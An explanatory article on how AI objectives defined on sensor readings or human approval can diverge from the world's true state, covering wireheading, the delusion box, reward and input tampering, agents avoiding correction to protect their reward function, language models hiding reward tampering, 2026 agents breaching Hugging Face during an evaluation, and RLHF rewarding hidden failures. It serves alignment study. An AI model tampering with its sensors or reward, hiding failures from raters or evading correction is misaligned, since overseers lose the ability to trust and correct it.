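# Objectives on sensor readings, on human approval, and on the unobserved state of the world

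## Agents, observations and the parts of the world no one observes

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the quantity that designers train or direct a system to maximize. The designers usually care about an outcome in the world, such as a clean floor or a correct diagnosis, but the system can only add up numbers that reach it, such as sensor readings, reward signals or a human rater's marks. Most of the time these numbers rise as the outcome improves, but the system may be able to raise them without bringing about the outcome.

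AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Some researchers in it make the strong claim that, because of this gap, a safe objective has to concern the state of the world, which no one observes directly and a system can only infer. Some also claim that any proposal to reduce the alignment problem to one smaller problem will end up needing such an objective. Both claims use vocabulary that comes mostly from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, and the example of a lost robot is a good way to introduce it.

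### A robot that cannot see where it is

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that travels through a large office building from one hallway intersection to the next. It has a map, but it sometimes stays put or overshoots when it tries to move, and its sensors can register a corridor as a corner or a T-junction as an L-junction. The robot is the agent and the building is its environment. At each step the robot takes an action and then receives an observation from its sensors. The state is the condition of the environment, as far as it matters to what happens next, which here is the robot's position.

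The robot receives only observations, not its position, and many positions produce the same observation. *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey by Murphy (2024), gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building. Each place may require a different action.

The standard formal model of this predicament is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, and three functions:

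- The transition function P(s′|s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- The observation function P(o|s) gives the probability of observation o when the environment is in state s. (Kaelbling and colleagues let it depend on the last action too.)
- The reward function R(s, a) turns a state and an action into a number.

The agent's task is to choose actions that maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If every observation revealed the state, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state.

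The observation function matters most for this subject. It describes the channel, the process by which the state of the world produces a signal. Anyone who has only the signal has to infer the state from it.

The material for that reasoning is the history h, the record of all observations and actions so far. Histories get long, so Kaelbling and colleagues compress them into a belief state b, a probability distribution over states. When the agent takes action a and then receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each state s′:

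b′(s′) = P(o|s′) · Σₛ P(s′|s, a) b(s) / P(o|b, a)

The agent takes every state it might have been in, works out where the action would have led from there, and weights each destination by how probable the observation would be there. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the model is right, this compression discards no fact about the past that would improve the agent's estimate of the present state.

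In a small example from the same paper, a robot moves along a row of four cells. The third is the goal, which looks distinctive, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary cell. It moves east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If it does not see the goal, its belief over the four cells becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot now has good grounds for thinking that it is at the eastern end, although both observations were identical and the latest one alone could not have supported that conclusion.

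An agent can use a belief state to pursue a reward that depends on a state it never sees. For each action, it averages R(s, a) over the possible states, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that state. "Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" acknowledges that this looks like rewarding an agent for "merely believing" that it is in a good state. The paper answers that the belief state gives the true probabilities, because the agent computes it from a correct model of the world. This answer may not hold for a system that learns its own model, since that model could be wrong.

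### Latent variables, learned models and learned rewards

The robot's position is a latent variable, meaning a variable in a model of the world that no one observes directly and that an agent or a scientist has to infer. Together, such variables describe the latent state. Latent variables can be coarse or detailed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model whose variables range from whether a diamond is in a room to the voltage on a particular wire. In the office-building problem, a person wrote the list of states and so knows what each one means, but a learned model may contain latent variables that no one has named. Some predictors don't need explicit latent variables. Murphy points out that one can sum the hidden state out of a POMDP and train a model to predict the next observation directly from the history.

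A system uses a world model to infer what is happening and to predict what its actions will cause. Engineers often train this model instead of writing it by hand. In a common design that Murphy describes, an encoder network turns an observation, such as a camera image, into values for a set of latent variables. A dynamics network predicts the next values from the current ones and the agent's action, and a decoder turns them back into a predicted image. Training compares the predicted image with the actual one but never compares the latent variables with the world, so they take whatever values help predict the image. Other designs don't predict images. MuZero, a planning system, learns a model that predicts rewards, the value of positions and the choice of actions, and its training doesn't require the model to represent anything that doesn't help with those predictions.

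Researchers can check a learned model against the true state of the world only where that state is recorded. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that builds a POMDP from observations, without access to the hidden states, and then plans over belief states. The paper compares it with a system that had access to those states while learning. The experimenters measured the accuracy of the new system's beliefs only as a diagnostic, not for training. When tuned, the system with access to the states did best with its exploration setting at zero, while the new system needed a positive setting because it had to act to find out what state it was in.

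Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent on rewards. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. It receives a reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Model-free methods adjust the policy, or a set of estimated values, directly from this experience. Model-based methods also learn a world model and use it to work out what to do. Both kinds of method use the reward numbers, not the designers' reasons for assigning them.

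Planning with a learned model means trying out actions in the model before taking any in the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu build their report around an example, a security system that operates the machinery of a vault with a diamond in it. A learned predictor takes in the stream of camera images and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the images the camera would show if the system carried out the sequence. People judge how good the predicted videos are, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. People judge the videos instead of the actions because some sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. The system then searches through many sequences and executes the one whose predicted video scores best, without any step that scores the diamond itself.

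Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from human judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents for video games and simulated robots this way. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers then fitted a reward function r̂ so that the sum of its values over a clip would predict the choices:

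P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

The agent trained on r̂ while people were still supplying comparisons. About an hour of human time was enough for behaviours such as a backflip, which had no obvious formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Lambert calls RLHF's reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

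### Three places to define an objective

The textbook POMDP and the systems just described define reward differently. Kaelbling and colleagues define it on states, which they can do because they assume a complete and correct model. A planner can use that model to look up the reward of a state that no one has observed. Someone who trains an agent in the real world needs an actual number at each step and has to get it from something measurable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues make this point about a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, whose reward, they write, "will need to be a function of the robot's sensors".

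An objective on the signal, R(o), depends on the instrument reading or rating available at the moment of scoring. An objective on the history, R(h), depends on the whole record of observations and actions, so two identical readings can score differently if different actions led to them. An objective on the state, R(s), depends on the latent variable itself, not only on the signals it normally produces.

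In practice, the difference between a reward on the signal and a reward on the history is a matter of degree. The basic version of the 2017 preference method scores a single observation and action, the version for Atari games scores the last four observations, and a third, suggested in a footnote, scores the entire sequence when the agent cannot see the full state. Unlike R(s), all of these can be computed without knowing the state. Whether a reward on the history, or on the agent's beliefs, could replace a reward on the state is a question for later.

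A simplified version of the vault makes the difference measurable. The diamond and camera come from the Alignment Research Center's report. The third action below adapts an idea from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which studies agents that influence the reward process instead of doing the task. In its grid world, an agent earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its view of a goal area, and can add fake ones to that view, like "little pictures that the agent tapes to a portion of its camera lens". The probabilities are illustrative and come from neither work.

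The system in charge of the vault has three options. It can guard the diamond, which keeps it in place with probability 0.9 and leaves the camera accurate. It can do nothing, which keeps the diamond in place with probability 0.5 and also leaves the camera accurate. Or it can tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The diamond then stays with probability 0.5, as if the system had done nothing, but the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 whether or not the diamond is still there.

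In the POMDP, the state specifies whether the diamond is there and whether a photograph covers the lens. With the lens clear, P(camera shows a diamond|s) is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is gone. With the photograph in place, it is 0.99 in both cases. Taping the photograph over the lens therefore doesn't change the laws of the environment, including the observation function. It moves the environment into a state where the camera's reading no longer depends on the diamond.

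The camera objective gives a score of 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. The diamond objective gives a score of 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise. An action's expected score under the camera objective is the sum, over states, of the probability of the state after that action times the probability that the camera shows a diamond in that state. For guarding, this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. For taping, it is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99. Under the diamond objective, the expected score is the probability that the diamond stays in the vault.

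| Action | Objective on the camera reading | Objective on the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Tape the photo over the lens | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A system that maximises the camera objective tapes the photograph, while one that maximises the diamond objective guards the vault. Taping protects the diamond no better than idling does, and with probability 0.495 it ends with a diamond on the screen and an empty vault. Every other action scores the same under both objectives, so an engineer who tested the camera objective only on guarding and idling would have found nothing wrong with it.

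## Wireheading and sensor tampering

Taping a photograph over the vault's camera is an example of a problem that researchers found in animals before they studied it in machines. In 1954 Olds and Milner published an experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. According to Everitt and colleagues, the electrode reached the brain's pleasure centre, and the rats quickly became addicted to the button, even forgetting to eat and sleep. Eating is normally both good for a rat and pleasant, but the button gave the rats pleasure without food.

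"Wireheading" is named after the wire of an electrode implanted in the brain to stimulate its reward centres. In AI it means gaining reward by acting on the mechanism that issues it, though authors differ on exactly what counts. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. They argue that a moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward.

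In their model, a referee looks at the state of the world s, including the chessboard, and issues a verdict u(s). The agent receives the number r = d(u(s)), where d represents what the agent has done to its own sensors. The function d leaves the verdict unchanged if the sensors are intact, and returns 1 regardless of the verdict if the agent has rigged them.

A reinforcement-learning agent ranks actions by the reward r it expects to receive, while an agent with the function u built in ranks them by the state it expects to bring about. As with the camera and diamond objectives for the vault, rigging the sensors is the best strategy for the first agent but not for the second, because a rigged sensor doesn't win the game. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives whoever enters it the most pleasant delusions, which only the reinforcement-learning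 agent would enter.

### The delusion box

The worry is older than this model. According to a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement-learning agent, would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. In 2011, Ring and Orseau formalized a similar idea as a device called the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

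The box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. Every observation passes through it, and at each step the agent may write the program that the box runs. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can have it output anything. Ring and Orseau then asked which agents would use it. Their agents are idealised variants of AIXI that consider every computable environment consistent with their experience and choose the action with the highest expected value. The agents differ in what they value:

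- The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to make that part always equal to 1, the maximum.
- The goal-seeking agent gets credit once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and gets more credit the sooner this happens. It has the box display the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for each observation it predicts correctly. It has the box produce a predictable sequence.
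- The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It does not consistently use the box, because the output of its own program would teach it nothing about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that it has such a box. Let p be the probability it assigns to having one and r̄ the reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's expected reward is more than p if it uses the box and less than 1 − p(1 − r̄) if it doesn't, so it will use the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs to be more confident before it switches.

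Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and don't claim to have proved them all. The result for the knowledge-seeker is about an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

A deluded agent may still be very active. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it can still see and reason. Ring and Orseau next let the environment modify the agent's code. The agent with the box then gets the maximum reward, which it could lose only by losing its program. In the simple case they analyse, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to preserve its code. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to get one.

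### Reward function, inputs and gaming

The delusion box puts all interference just before the agent's senses. Everitt and colleagues divide the reward process into parts. Sensors collect information about the world, a program turns that information into a number, and people may update the program as they learn what they want. Everitt and colleagues call the program the implemented reward function, to distinguish it from the one the designers intended.

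Reward function tampering means interfering with the program that computes an agent's reward, with its output, or with the feedback that trains it. In some versions of Super Mario, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

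Input tampering gives the reward program false information without changing the program itself. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver, use it to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The rule "reward the car for arriving" is correct, but the program receives a false position.

An agent can also get unintended reward when its program is intact and its information is accurate, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon discovers that turning in circles is an optimal way to do this. The robot really is moving without hitting anything. Researchers call this gaming. A better-written reward could prevent it, whereas rewording "arrive at the destination" would not fix the car's GPS.

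Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, but this isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as changing the relationship between the world and the readings beyond its intended range. Their definition of reward function tampering depends on the conditions under which designers expect the program to match their intentions, for instance that the agent doesn't avoid the person who corrects it. An observer who knew everything about the environment except these intentions could not tell which actions were tampering. Everitt and colleagues also treat input tampering as a form of gaming in which the agent gives the reward function false inputs.

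### Tracing the incentive with causal diagrams

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause that event and the event would increase its reward.

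In a diagram, influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive to influence the variable, since the effect along the path might be zero.

An agent makes a decision A₁, which affects the next state S₂, which determines the reward R₂. Designers want the agent to earn its reward along this path, A₁ → S₂ → R₂. If the agent can also change the settings of the reward function, θ₂, it can influence its reward along a second path, A₁ → θ₂ → R₂, which bypasses the state the designers care about. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1).

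They illustrate the claim with a small grid in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting θ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings wrongly reward rocks. If the agent walks over a tile that represents the user, the settings change to the correct ones. If it stands on one of the two tiles that represent the settings, it flips that setting. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to make both settings +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

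For input tampering, the reward function now receives an observation instead of the state. The diagram has an extra variable, θ^O, which describes how the features that matter to the task appear in the observation. The path is now A₁ → θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂. The agent's action changes the relationship between world and observation, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. This is Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function.

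In the corresponding grid, the agent can put fake diamonds on the lens. It sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to one of those positions. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four positions with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without needing a real diamond there.

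Claim 6 is about which behavior the objective rewards, and it doesn't imply that a particular trained system will discover how to tamper. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. They model an agent that learns while acting in the environment that produces its rewards, and leave training on previously collected data to future work.

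### When the agent needs the same sensor

An agent that tampers with a sensor may also lose information that it needs. If the agent and the reward function share one camera, a photograph over the lens keeps both from receiving information about the actual scene. The diagrams show this as another path, from the observation to the agent's next decision and then to a later reward. This path gives the agent some reason to keep the observation informative.

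This reason is stronger the more the agent still needs to see. Suppose, for illustration, that in the vault example guarding earns an average reward of 0.9 per step and taping the photograph over the camera earns 0.99. Over 100 steps, guarding earns 90. If the blinded agent faces a 1% risk at each step of being put out of action by something it could have seen, taping earns only about 63, because the agent is unlikely to last all 100 steps. If the risk is 0.1%, taping earns about 94, which is more than guarding. If the agent has a second camera for its own use, it can tape over the one that feeds the reward function without blinding itself, and taping earns 99.

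More generally, Everitt and colleagues argue that when the agent and the reward function have different observations, the disincentive to tamper disappears and the net incentive to tamper grows. Sharing an observation is also a weak safeguard by itself. In their grid, the agent and the reward function share one, but the best policy still covers the view with fake diamonds, presumably because the agent can find the goal area without a clear view. Sharing doesn't stop Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent from tampering either, since it can alter the reward part of the observation and leave the rest untouched.

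### Judging futures by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy for reward function tampering to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code. An ordinary agent scores each future step of a plan with the reward function that will be in force at that step, so it can gain by changing the function. The remedy is to score every future step with the current function instead. For an agent planning at step k, the objective changes from Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; θₖ).

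The rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, contains two rocks and a diamond, and at the start a rock counts +1 and a diamond −1. Suppose the agent flips the diamond setting and pushes all three objects into the goal area. They are worth 3 under the altered reward function, more than the 2 it would get by leaving the settings alone and bringing in only the rocks. Under the present function they are worth 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than 2, so flipping the setting is a loss.

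This agent is still collecting rocks, though, and its designers would like to correct it. After a correction, its later actions would serve a different function from the one it plans with now. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two agent designs. The first takes this change into account when planning, which gives it a reason to protect its present function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The second plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason either to avoid the user or to seek correction. In the grid, it passes the user, receives the right settings and gathers diamonds as intended. Which design is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people change it.

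The result relies on assumptions that may fail in practice. The reward function must not itself affect the world. If others can read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward at each step must also depend only on the state, not on the current reward function.

Scoring plans with the present reward function does not prevent sensor tampering. Suppose the function gives 1 when the camera image shows a diamond. The system simulates taping a photograph of a diamond over the lens and predicts that the image will show a diamond with probability 0.99. The present reward function therefore gives this plan an expected score of 0.99, higher than the score for guarding the diamond. The plan leaves the reward function unaltered and changes only the relationship between the diamond and the image.

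It is harder to hold the relationship between the world and the reading fixed as well, by asking what the camera would have shown if nobody had interfered with it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function is a program the agent can run on any input, while this relationship takes a state of the world as its input, which makes it much harder to query. To work out what an untouched camera would show, the system would first have to estimate whether the diamond is there, which is the latent state the camera was supposed to stand in for.

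A later section covers the remedies that Everitt and colleagues offer for input tampering, which define rewards on the whole history or on the agent's beliefs. Rewards defined on a model of the world can also fail when the model is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who models a pistol as a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

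### Treating the true reward as something to infer

Another family of remedies treats the intended reward function as a latent variable. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward its designers intended, which it never observes, and treats their corrections as evidence about that reward. Forging the corrections wouldn't change what the designers intended, so the agent gains nothing by doing it. In the grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's updates are trustworthy, and it wouldn't learn from a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

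Under assumptions similar to those above, this agent's only incentive regarding the corrections is to make them more informative. This is mostly welcome, but it could include forcefully interrogating the user. A deeper problem is that the agent needs to know how corrections depend on intentions to interpret them. It can't learn this from its data, because the intended rewards never appear there, so the designers have to specify it. If they get it wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative and ignore it.

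Everitt and Hutter's 2016 proposal applies a related idea to the chess player with rigged sensors. For each state, the agent estimates the probability that it will receive a given reward and the probability that the true utility function, about which it is uncertain, would assign that reward. The designers build the agent so that the two probabilities agree as long as its sensors are intact.

An agent that rigs its sensors expects a reward of 1 with near certainty. But if it has no idea which positions in a game win, and rewards can be −1, 0 or 1, it gives only a one-third probability that the true utility function would assign 1. Everitt and Hutter's proposal forbids any action that could lead to this kind of mismatch between the reward the agent expects and its estimate of the true utility. They prove that, under this restriction, the agent's objective no longer depends on the reward signal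 and becomes the expected utility of the resulting state. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, but they do have to supply a range of possible utility functions over states that is consistent with the agent's predictions of reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly, and their analysis covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

### What the training data can tell an agent about its goal

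So far the agent's objective has been part of its design. A learning agent may have to work out what its reward depends on from experience that doesn't settle the question. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider people who give an agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. Cohen et al. argue that no observation can refute this, because every satisfactory outcome in the agent's data came with a reward.

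Suppose a display shows a number that measures how well things are going, and a camera pointed at the display passes the number to the agent as its reward. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the display, and another is that it is whatever number the camera captures. As long as nothing comes between the display and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, so more training of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

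To find out whether its reward is the number on the display or the number the camera sees, the agent has to interfere, for example by holding a card with a high number in front of the lens. The card will raise the reward only if the reward is what the camera sees. Since the agent receives what the camera passes on, the reward will rise, and the agent will learn that it can get a high reward without improving anything.

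The argument depends on whether the agent considers both hypotheses and judges the test worth the effort. An agent with a strong initial bias towards the display hypothesis might never run it. Cohen and colleagues argue that the ambiguity follows from a few assumptions about an advanced agent that learns its goal and plans in an unknown environment. They also discuss ways to avoid the problem, such as training agents to imitate people or to look only a short way ahead, and explain their concerns about each. Whether today's trained models pursue reward at all is a separate dispute, discussed with the objections to the general argument.

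### Experiments with tampering

Theory about ideal agents doesn't show how often real systems tamper. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) is among the earlier empirical work on measurement tampering, in which a system alters the measurements that people use to determine success. A detector has to determine whether the measurements look good because the outcome is good or because a system has tampered with them.

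In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues put language models through a sequence of tasks designed to offer increasing opportunities to cheat. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, report that the models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these cases the model tried to hide what it had done. The rate is low even though the experimenters had created the opportunity.

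Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what happens when an agent gets an easy way to tamper. The agents trained in small grid worlds on a task reward plus a bonus. The bonus came from four internal quantities, or "needs", each linked to an event such as picking something up or opening a door. The agent received a bonus when an event reduced a need. Metoyer searched over the strengths of these needs with two methods, in 1,560 training runs in total, and kept one version of the bonus from each method. In a task that required fetching a key and opening a door, the average success rate over the course of training was 0.286 with the task reward alone, and 0.837 and 0.867 with the two versions of the bonus added. Metoyer used the version that averaged 0.837 to test for tampering.

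Metoyer trained new agents on the same task, 20 with an extra action that set all the needs to zero for free and 20 without it. He had preregistered the prediction that learning would collapse. Average success was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it. All 20 agents without the action ended up solving the task, compared with 4 of the 20 that had it. Metoyer classifies the reset as input tampering, a term from Everitt and colleagues, because it changes the values that the reward function reads.

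Unlike the rats, these agents didn't press the button obsessively. Towards the end of training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among seven actions. They didn't need to press it often, because a single press at the first step earned the maximum bonus of about 0.640 per episode. They collected 0.637 on average. Since they could collect the bonus at the start, it no longer guided them to the key. The experiment covers one small task and one bonus, and Metoyer supplied the shortcut himself. But the search that selected the bonus gave no protection against the shortcut, because the shortcut wasn't available during the search.

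In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for tampering that nobody had set up. They studied systems that improve by rewriting their own harness, the software that runs a language model on tasks and scores and stores the results. In their opening illustration, an otherwise harmless change includes two lines that overwrite the recorded accuracy with a perfect 1.0. Everitt and colleagues would count this as reward function tampering, because their definition includes tampering with the function's output.

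To test whether such edits can be detected, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits, one harmful and one harmless, in real recorded changes and asked several models to pick out the harmful ones. The best classifier, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4% of the time. For the audit of real runs they chose a cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna, which had located 74.9% of the planted harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It flagged tampering in all five audited systems, from 18.3% of iterations in AFlow to 84.6% in ADAS. In the two systems with the longest runs, some edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent 80 to 100 iterations later.

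These percentages are a model's judgments about code. An iteration can include many edits, so the chance of at least one false alarm may be well above 6.3%. Wang and colleagues also count problems such as missing components and wrongly attributed records, and their definition doesn't refer to the model's intent. The figures therefore don't measure how often a system acted to raise its score. They do suggest that an optimisation process that can edit its own evaluation introduces faulty edits, which can persist.

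The wider evidence was thin until recently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for reward hacking, a broader term that includes gaming, as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. It rested on two studies that found low rates of the behaviour and did not show it arising under natural conditions. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025.

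### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ozer and colleagues, drawing on an independent investigation, report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the intrusion. OpenAI reported that agents had searched for solutions to the evaluation's challenges. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

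An agent that copies an answer gets its mark from a scorer that is working properly, whereas an agent that investigates the scorer is examining the mechanism that issues the mark. Wireheading would begin with that mechanism, but finding out how a scorer works is not yet tampering with it. The agents in this case were also under evaluation, so the case by itself doesn't establish what they had learned to pursue in training.

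METR ran into a related problem when it measured the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for this model, which differ in how they score the attempts in which it cheated, and did not consider them robust. Choosing among them requires deciding which of the model's successes were real, which can't be determined from the task score.

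## Objectives defined on human approval

People often have to decide which of a system's successes are real. RLHF goes further and makes their judgments the objective. This is appealing because people can notice problems that no one thought to write into a score. But a rater doesn't observe the state of the world directly. Like a camera, she is a channel for information about it. She receives some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and gives a verdict that depends on that belief.

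A system can affect human approval without tampering with a sensor or the reward function. It can control the evidence the rater sees, by hiding a failure or leaving it out of a report. It can also influence how the rater interprets unaltered evidence, for example with a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

Raters can also make mistakes without any such influence. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was grasping it. The video was accurate, but it didn't let them tell the two states apart.

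### What RLHF maximises when raters see only part of what happens

Earlier proofs about RLHF assumed that raters see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped this assumption. In their model, the system knows the full state of its environment, while the rater sees only a sequence of observations. Let s⃗ be a sequence of states and G(s⃗) its return, the total reward the rater would give it if she knew exactly what had happened. The model adds three elements:

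- The observation kernel P(o|s) works like the observation function of a POMDP, but it describes what the rater sees instead of what the agent sees. Multiplying over time steps gives P(o⃗|s⃗), the probability of a whole sequence of observations.
- The belief B(s⃗|o⃗) is the probability that the rater assigns to the state sequence s⃗ after seeing o⃗. It can be the result of careful Bayesian reasoning, but it doesn't have to be.
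- The choice rule says which of two sequences the rater prefers. She estimates the return of each as Ĝ(o⃗) = Σ B(s⃗|o⃗) G(s⃗), and the larger the difference between the estimates, the more reliably she picks the higher one.

Standard RLHF takes no account of the rater's limited view and treats her verdict as a judgment of the actual states. It therefore learns a different return function:

G_obs(s⃗) = Σ P(o⃗|s⃗) Ĝ(o⃗)

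G_obs is how good the sequence looks to the rater, on average. The true value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average of G over the state sequences the policy produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the same sequences. By Proposition 4.1, a policy is optimal under RLHF if it maximises J_obs, assuming unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the rater.

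Lang and colleagues prove that how good a policy looks to the rater (J_obs) equals how good it is (J) if the rater knows the exact policy she is judging, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly. They call this case unrealistic. Such a rater could grade the policy correctly without watching it, because she could work out its expected return from what she already knows.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

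When G_obs and G differ, the rater has either overestimated or underestimated what happened. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error E⁺ of a sequence as G_obs − G when this is positive, and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). They use these averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which is normally the best policy under the true objective:

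- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the rater overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference policy and also a lower J. The rater underestimates it less, but the true outcome is worse.

"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the rater's beliefs that training rewards. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything.

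In the example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software while a rater reads the log. It first installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages. The rater dislikes this and subtracts an extra penalty if it hides a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time and the penalty is 1. Installing openly is worth 1 + 5 − 2.5 = 3.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 1 + 5 − 3 = 3.

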